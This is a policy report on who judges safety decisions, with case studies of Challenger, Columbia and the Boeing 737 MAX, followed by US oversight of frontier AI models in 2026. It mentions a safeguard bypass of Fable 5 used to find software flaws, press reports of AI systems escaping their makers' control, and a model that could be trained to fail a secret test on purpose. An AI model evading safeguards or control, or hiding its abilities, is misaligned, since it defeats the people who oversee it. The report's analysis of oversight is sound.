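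Moving the burden of proof can change a decision even if nobody's view of the facts changes. As an invented example, suppose that losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and that the evidence is consistent with the cold adding anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5 to the chance of losing it. Launching makes sense only if the added risk is below 1 in 1,000, so nobody can prove that the launch is safe or that it isn't. The shuttle waits if managers have to prove that launching is safe, and flies if engineers have to prove that it is dangerous.

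If managers must prove that a launch is safe, any vague worry can delay it. Better analysis reduces such delays, and the engineers could have made a stronger case from their data, but nobody on the call compared the damage on cold and warm flights. O-rings had been damaged on all four earlier flights launched with joints colder than 65°F, and on three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones is about 1 in 300.

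The officials with the final say never heard the argument about the O-rings. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his own level. Aldrich also didn't know that Mulloy had restricted launches the previous July because of O-ring damage and had then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the temperature limit. His testimony may reflect hindsight, but the presidential commission also thought that fully informed officials would very probably have waited.

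NASA treated another warning in much the same way. On launch morning, managers from Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, said they couldn't assure NASA that it was safe to launch with ice on the pad. Aldrich took this to mean that the ice added a small risk, not that Rockwell objected to launching. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission still criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof that launching was dangerous, though it agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous.

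The sociologist Diane Vaughan puts less weight on pressure from managers. Her idea of the "normalization of deviance", discussed in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), is that people gradually come to accept a fault as normal. Each time a shuttle returned with a damaged seal and nothing worse, the damage seemed less alarming. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in ordinary weather. If Vaughan is right, giving someone else the veto would have helped only if that person hadn't got used to the damage too.

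### *Columbia* and the missing pictures

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera showed the damage clearly. They asked a NASA manager, Wayne Hale, to get pictures of the wing from the military. This was the first of three requests, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

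By that afternoon, before any analysis had started, managers were saying that the strike was not a safety problem. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, was also due to help manage the next launch. If the foam was dangerous, NASA would have to delay that launch and perhaps an important part of the space station. In an e-mail, she called the earlier argument for flying despite foam losses "lousy", but at a meeting on 21 January she said there wasn't much anyone could do about the strike during the flight.

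According to The New York Times (2003), Ham heard the next day that somebody wanted pictures, and she later said that a long search had failed to find who was asking. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted the pictures, worked in the room where Ham said she had asked. He later regretted not speaking up at the management team's meeting. NASA cancelled its first requests to the Defense Department. In Aviation Week's *Management Tangle*, Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on the accident board, partly blamed confused management.

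The engineers studying the strike had no direct way to reach Ham's team. They had to show that the wing was damaged, but they had no pictures, and nothing else could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof.

The engineers had drafting authority here, and they also made mistakes. They estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which its developers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. They put the difference in size at the bottom of a crowded slide, under a title about how cautious the test data were. A manager could easily read the slide without realising that anyone's life was in danger.

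*Columbia* broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. According to Furniss, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. A later NASA study found that rescuing the crew with another shuttle would have been very difficult but feasible.

### An authority that doesn't own the schedule

The board blamed the way NASA had organised the shuttle programme. That one programme controlled the schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers that let a shuttle fly without meeting those requirements. NASA had listed 4,222 component failures that could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

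NASA had tried to solve this problem after *Challenger* by creating a safety office at headquarters. But government auditors pointed out in 1990 that safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. The board found the same arrangement in 2003. It also found that safety staff had been largely silent during *Columbia*'s flight.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board quoted by Warwick.

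The Columbia Accident Investigation Board based the idea partly on organisations with good records. The US Navy, which separates technical authority from programme management, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks launches for the US Air Force, reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for those launches, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. Differences in rockets, budgets and payloads may also explain part of this gap.

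NASA first gave this authority to named individuals called warrant holders. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported private complaints about how long it was taking to assess the next flight's risks, although Hale praised the warrant holders for a serious independent evaluation. NASA later moved to three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* says this change carried out the board's recommendation. According to an article NASA put online (2013), these officials have separate funding, approve waivers to the requirements they own, and sit on the boards that control projects.

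NASA's technical officials don't have an absolute veto. In July 2006, they appealed the shuttle programme's decision to launch because they were worried about foam. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, heard the appeal and let the flight go ahead. In a column that NASA (2013) put online, Griffin argued that the process had worked well. It clearly had in one respect, since the disagreement reached the head of the agency, whereas engineers' objections to launching Challenger in 1986 had not. The shuttle landed safely, but that doesn't prove the decision was right.

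NASA lost no more shuttles before it retired them in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the new authority made them safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the last 22 safely. It had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, which may have made them safer too.

In a more encouraging case, NASA decided in August 2024 to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its two astronauts. Boeing thought the capsule was safe, but NASA's experts couldn't agree on how risky its thrusters were, and this time NASA treated the uncertainty as a reason not to fly people.

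One status report carried by SpaceRef criticised NASA for endorsing the board's recommendations before working out which would reduce risk the most. After a disaster, an organisation can easily spend too much on preventing the same one again.

### Boeing employees who represent the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for American aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the testing and approval on its behalf. Boeing has a special unit for this, whose members legally represent the FAA while Boeing pays them, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the aviation blog View from the Wing.

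The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two airliners. Both crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing engineers wrote the safety assessment of the MCAS software, and the FAA let Boeing's unit approve it. An early design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight testing in 2016. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed the FAA's guidance and certification processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of the software, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

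Boeing also assumed, in line with federal guidelines, that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Business Jet Traveler reported that in 2016 an employee who was authorized to represent the FAA while being paid by Boeing raised concerns inside the company about the software, including its repeated activation, but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

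In September 2020, House investigators blamed the MAX crashes on failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and serious errors in government oversight, as Levin reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but a Republican-led Senate inquiry also criticised the FAA harshly. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

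FAA managers also overruled their own engineers. Some of the agency's specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but the managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about important details of systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve the people who join a manufacturer's unit, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

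### The defence of delegation

The best argument for delegation is that the FAA couldn't do the work itself. According to View from the Wing, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Boeing's engineers also know far more about their own aircraft. If the FAA had to repeat all their tests, it would approve aircraft much more slowly and might not find more faults.

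These numbers justify letting Boeing test aircraft and draft assessments, but not letting its managers control the careers of the people who approve that work. The FAA could also reserve a few critical judgements for its own staff, but it has to know which ones are critical, and with MCAS it depended on Boeing for that information.

After the crashes, the FAA took back one part of the work, the final certificate that says a finished aircraft is safe to operate.

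| Period | Who certified new 737 MAX aircraft | Who certified new 787 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2019 | Boeing | Boeing |
| November 2019 to February 2022 | FAA | Boeing |
| February 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks | Boeing and FAA in alternate weeks |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

Having FAA inspectors certify every new MAX was an odd remedy for the crashes, because MCAS was a design fault and the final certificate mainly confirms that an aircraft was built to its approved design. It also had limited success in catching factory mistakes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and the FAA was already certifying every new MAX when Boeing delivered that aircraft. An independent inspector at the end of the production line can't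 easily see parts that workers have already covered with a wall.

The FAA's wider supervision had problems too. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that another inspector general's audit found the FAA's audits of Boeing were neither comprehensive nor targeted using data. It also reports that officials tried to return the certificates to Boeing in August 2023 without objective criteria, and for the 787 after only three inspections.

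The FAA did better when it later let Boeing resume issuing some certificates. It renewed the Boeing unit's general authority for three years in May 2025, and from that September it and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). It now wants its inspectors to spend more time earlier in the manufacturing process.

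The two groups alternated weeks and certified similar aircraft from the same factories, so the comparison was much fairer than most evidence on delegation. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, and eight months is too short to reveal rare failures. The trial also involved routine checks of finished aircraft, so it is little evidence that Boeing would judge another system like MCAS well. Boeing's unit still can't approve a new model on its own. The FAA itself has since certified the MAX 10, according to CAPA's *Federal Aviation Administration Issues Certification for Boeing 737 MAX-10*.

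### Learning from failures alone

Investigators studied these three cases because they ended in disaster, which makes them a biased sample. In a hypothetical set of 100 launches, engineers object to 20, managers overrule them every time, and one of the 20 fails. If none of the other 80 fails, the objections were a useful warning, but if four of them fail, the launches that engineers opposed were no more dangerous than the rest. Someone who investigates only the failure that followed an objection will find overruled engineers in both cases and can't tell which one is true.

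We also can't tell from the three cases how many safe flights a stronger veto would have delayed. Griffin overruled specialists in 2006, and the crew returned safely. Managers have probably overruled specialists many times without an accident, on projects that nobody investigated.

The investigators could, however, trace how warnings got lost, and their findings most strongly support sending objections to the final decider along with the recommendation, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. *Challenger*'s top officials didn't know about Thiokol's objections, Ham didn't hear from the engineers who wanted pictures, and the FAA didn't hear from its representative at Boeing. Passing on these warnings would have taken very little effort.

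The evidence moderately supports taking control of safety waivers, and of safety staff's pay and promotion, away from managers who are responsible for the schedule. NASA's safety staff and Boeing's representatives both depended on the organisations they were supposed to check. But Thiokol's engineers spoke bluntly to their own bosses and were still overruled, so independence wouldn't always have been enough.

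The right burden of proof depends on how serious a delay would be and whether anyone can undo a mistake. On 27 January, Thiokol first suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon, which was minor compared with the loss of seven lives. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause training after an unexplained alarm follows similar reasoning.

These cases give little support for having outsiders write the first draft. Thiokol's engineers, NASA's film analysts and Boeing's test pilot noticed the problems because they were close to the work. Outside analysts would have had to rely on them to learn about the O-rings, the foam and the slow pilot reactions.

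## Who judges frontier AI models in the US government

The US government's specialists in testing AI models work at CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that might have tested Tarn 5. Unlike the FAA, which can refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft, they have no power to refuse a model. During 2026, officials in Washington began to stop and clear releases of powerful models, but these specialists had little say in the biggest decisions.

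### Testing without a veto

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment. That month it also announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

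In that announcement, NIST (2026) explained that developers often remove some or all of the safeguards from the versions of a model they give CAISI. Testers can then find out what the model can do, including what the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Companies can choose to use the results to improve their products.

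Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the companies or the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In May, officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Models were therefore released by default, and CAISI had neither the right to decide on a release nor a veto over it. It barely had drafting authority either, because no official had to make a decision after reading its reports.

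CAISI is also small, and published figures for its budget differ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer gives about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, which CAISI received from a government technology fund and is spending over two years.

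This explains most of a larger disagreement about how CAISI's budget compares with that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that CAISI gets about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The first ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million if CAISI gets $10 million, and the second implies almost $90 million if CAISI gets $15 million. The first is a better guide to CAISI's regular funding, and the second to what it can spend this year.

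### A director for four days

In April 2026 CAISI got a new director, Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him four days later. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Pentagon had been fighting the company over limits on military use of its models and had declared it a supply chain risk in February.

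Burns's removal showed the rest of CAISI's staff that the White House controlled careers there. It isn't evidence that the White House suppressed a test result, because Burns had no time to publish a finding that anyone could object to. The director formally answers to the head of NIST, who answers to Lutnick, but the White House could end the director's job within a week. Chris Fall took over from Burns and resigned after a few months. By November he had no permanent successor, and the head of NIST was filling in.

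Also in April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took charge of the administration's response and met Anthropic's chief executive on 17 April. The White House had paid little attention to model testing until then, but many senior officials now wanted to be involved.

### The order of 2 June

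Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and security in late May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had raised objections with him personally.

BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences between the May draft and the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days, though some people in industry had wanted 14. The draft also told the drafting agencies to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order told them to consult the commerce secretary through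 that director. CAISI's advice now had to go through a cabinet member with other concerns, such as trade.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* splits the work among several agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian ones.

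| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build secret tests of hacking ability and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House cyber and science offices, and Commerce through NIST |
| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director | The White House cyber and science offices, CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House cyber and science offices, and Commerce through NIST |
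| Decide whether to release the model | The developer | Nobody |

The second row doesn't include Commerce, which has the government's most experienced testers of AI models. The order doesn't require the NSA director to ask them whether a particular model is dangerous, though it doesn't forbid this.

The NSA director's decision is an assessment, like OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical, and doesn't determine whether the developer may release the model. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines, but even the May draft had forbidden this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

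The government can apply the label without a company's consent, even if the company refuses to hand over its model. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA decides using a secret benchmark that a developer "can't see or contest". The agencies may share their assessments with developers but don't have to.

The security agencies have a good reason for this secrecy. They know which networks foreign hackers are trying to enter and which flaws nobody has yet repaired, and they can't put that knowledge in a public test. A developer that saw the questions could also train its next model to fail them. But a secret test is harder to correct. Very few civilians could read the Cold War's nuclear war plan, and empty airstrips stayed on its target list until an outsider examined it closely. Similar mistakes could remain in a benchmark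 that only a few agencies can see.

### The public reports stop

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The sources also said that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in judging models, and that some officials thought the order had told a new group to do CAISI's existing job.

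Documents do not confirm all of this account. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) questioned the halt in June, but the senator was also relying on press reports. The halt is well established because the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing. The claims about Cairncross's role and motives rest on anonymous accounts. A White House spokeswoman said at the time that the whole administration was working closely together.

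CAISI's supporters objected for three main reasons. The unit had some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Companies were used to giving it sensitive models. And because it was a civilian agency, it could share its findings with outside researchers, which intelligence agencies rarely do.

OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked for it to get more money and responsibilities. That support should carry limited weight, though, because CAISI can't block OpenAI's products and the likely alternative was a tester with more power. Transformer also reported that the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of its June models each listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some and kept them secret, but while it can't publish, nobody outside the government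 can compare the two institutes fairly.

### The order against Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, without first holding a comment round, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order did not give specific reasons.

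Anthropic learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about what the findings meant.

The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, the government had a strong case for acting immediately, because anyone in the world could have used Fable 5 to attack a bank or a hospital.

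Anthropic replied that the method revealed nothing special. It gave the same tasks to eight weaker models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

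Anthropic made a more specific case and named the models it had used, but it was defending its own product, and outsiders did not have Amazon's report. CAISI could have helped settle the matter. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI was no longer publishing, so the public had only Anthropic's account of the researchers' opinion.

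### Who decided to stop Anthropic, and who relented

The order has never been public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export law, under which Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Commerce regularly uses such letters to stop sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before used one against every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

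As commerce secretary, Lutnick therefore held the formal power. But according to Transformer, he mattered less than others, and the decision came out of a struggle between people the president listens to, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested it days before the shutdown, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision.

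In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy leader lets better-informed subordinates decide in practice. In Transformer's account, however, informal power went to the people closest to the president rather than those who knew most about the AI model. No published document contradicts this account, but it relies heavily on unnamed sources and other journalists' reporting, and people who lose a power struggle have reasons to describe it unkindly.

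The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped harmless requests from programmers more often.

The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models. He wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Four weeks earlier, Trump's order had ruled out mandatory approval.

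Officials who believed the worst about the bypass were right to stop first and investigate later, for the same reason that OpenAI's staff pause a training run after an unexplained alarm. What they did next is harder to defend, because experts could have compared Fable 5 with older models in a few days, and the government could have told Anthropic its concerns on the first evening. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

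### GPT-5.6 waits for permission

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had asked for a limited release and knew who the partners were. It also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, Cairncross's cyber office and Michael Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Quartz also described a memo in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Altman later said publicly that safety testing was fine, but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers".

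Choosing who may use a model in the meantime goes further than a veto, because it can give one bank or software company weeks of access that its competitors don't have. Under the June order, developers and the government may select early partners together, but the order contains no criteria for the choice, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes.

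OpenAI's own assessment gave no reason for a ban, since it put the strongest version, Sol, below the Critical level for hacking. Sol could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produce parts of an attack, but it had not built a complete attack without help.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Reuters reported that Commerce had authorised a wide release, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. OpenAI planned the launch for the next day, 13 days after the limited one. The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* noted that OpenAI, the White House and Commerce did not immediately comment on the report.

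OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted it with the binding order on Anthropic. No law forced OpenAI to wait. But two weeks earlier the government had shut down a competitor's best models, and it could probably have done the same to OpenAI, so its request worked much like a veto.

The two cases were similar in practice when compared on the four questions from the start of this report. This version omits the comment round because neither company is known to have had a formal one.

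| Question | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Anthropic, CAISI, the British institute and others before the order; Amazon found the bypass; CAISI tested again before the lifting | OpenAI and outside testers, then CAISI |
| Who drafted? | Commerce reportedly issued the order, but its author is unknown; no assessment is public | Unknown; two White House offices reportedly made the request |
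| Who decided? | Commerce formally; people close to the president, by unnamed accounts | OpenAI formally; Commerce reportedly gave the clearance |
| What was the default? | Launch until 12 June, then no access until Commerce changed its mind | Launch in law, delay in practice |

The second row has the least information. Somebody must have summarised the Amazon report for the officials who acted on it, and that person chose whether to describe the finding as a routine bypass or as a way to access Mythos's full capabilities. That choice may have influenced the officials more than any test did, and nobody outside the government knows who made it.

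CAISI apparently had more influence in July than in June. Officials waited for its tests before deciding on GPT-5.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since nobody has published what CAISI found or whether officials would have released the model anyway.

### What the delays cost

Sacks and other White House advisers worried that too much testing would slow American companies down, whichever agency was in charge. Events that summer partly supported this concern. Fable 5's customers lost the model overnight, and foreign companies learned that the US government could shut off an American product without notice. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so customers who had been cut off had an obvious reason to try it.

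The advisers' argument is stronger against unpredictable delay than against testing itself. OpenAI lost 13 days, less than the 14-day maximum some in the industry had asked for, though officials had also seen the model before the limited launch. A company can plan for a fixed two-week test, which its customers hardly notice, but not for an order that arrives on a Friday evening with no end date.

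### An unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished roughly on time. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

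Some of its contents have become public. The White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The same day, Cairncross was urging the rest of the world to adopt American open models. The exemption spares smaller developers a burden, and Chinese developers would ignore the programme anyway. But it leaves out the models for which testing before release would help most, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off.

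The NSA took a leading part. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). CAISI also kept a role, which Transformer had heard would be "crucial". Without the text, outsiders can't tell which agency writes the assessment when both have tested a model, or what happens if they disagree.

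Which agency writes the summary matters because the two have different expertise. The NSA's specialists know a lot about attacks and secret networks, and the order covers only hacking. CAISI also tests for dangers such as biological weapons, and its staff know more about how a model might hide its abilities. If the NSA writes the summary, a model that is poor at hacking but useful for making biological weapons could pass without anyone having to examine it.

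The NSA may also have interests of its own. It looks for flaws in foreign systems to spy through them, so a model that finds such flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. This is a reason to let another agency see the results, though it doesn't mean that the NSA's director would mislabel a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to accept a voluntary safety pact and do "tremendous self-policing". The administration did not say how it would check whether they did. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the Super Intelligence Force after Trump's preferred term for AI.

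Clayton is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the group has 120 days to write about the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's proper role. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. The group will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

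The task force has drafting authority over who should judge AI models in future, but it doesn't judge individual models itself. Its charter allows the administration to extend its work or pass its functions to an agency. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* drew on a Wall Street Journal account of that charter and listed some of the members, including Vice President JD Vance, Wiles, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

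Putting Sacks and Bessent in the same group has advantages because they have disagreed about how rigorously to test models and would have to argue in front of colleagues. This somewhat resembles George's multiple advocacy. But the known members are mostly senior officials and investors, so they will depend on CAISI or the NSA for technical evidence. The press accounts also don't mention anyone responsible for making sure the weaker side is heard.

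Part of the answer may already be settled. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the group would leave risk management mainly to industry. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes Bessent saying that it is "the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility". Clayton stressed the danger of not being first. A group that starts from these positions could still recommend a stronger tester, but it is unlikely to recommend giving that tester a veto.

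### Closer to the president

CAISI's name changed that autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its reporting line may have changed too. The evidence for this comes from unnamed officials.

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, a White House official, blamed poor coordination with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job.

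On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been "asked to informally report" to an office of the White House, citing two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't answer its specific questions. The accounts are compatible, but they differ on whether staff were moving to another office or only reporting to new bosses, and neither cites an order making the change official.

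Some people who welcome the move told the Associated Press that being nearer to Trump could give the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the point about prominence. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 before the shutdown, but people with better access to the president decided what to do. The person making the decision wanted to read what McNamara's analysts wrote, which gave them influence that CAISI lacked.

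The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget. Kratsios told a House committee in July, before the reported move, that CAISI needed more resources to hire experts who could earn far more at private companies. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. The White House could help by asking Congress for the money, but it could do that wherever the staff worked.

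Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the industry. They have no example yet, and one would be hard to find because the reports are secret. But the conditions for it exist. The White House removed one director within days, the unit has no permanent head, and the people who would receive an unwelcome result also want American companies to stay ahead of China.

An informal arrangement makes this worse than an official one would. The Pentagon's analysts openly worked for McNamara, and the Joint Chiefs received his drafts, sent in objections and could read his written answers. If a White House office edits a CAISSI assessment, the NSA, the developer and Congress may never see the original. Kratsios and Cairncross could have most of the benefits of closeness with fewer of the dangers if the decider received the testers' original text with any White House comments attached.

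## How Britain, the EU and proposed US laws place the judgement

The White House moved its model testers closer to the president without publishing an order. Britain and the European Union have said publicly where their testers sit and what they may do, and three bills before Congress would do the same for the United States. British testers can only advise. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a model off the market, and the bills would give the US Commerce Department a similar power. All these testers work, or would work, inside a body that also wants AI companies to grow. In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power.

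### British testers without a veto

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 to encourage investment and the use of AI in public services. No law requires developers to show the institute their models.

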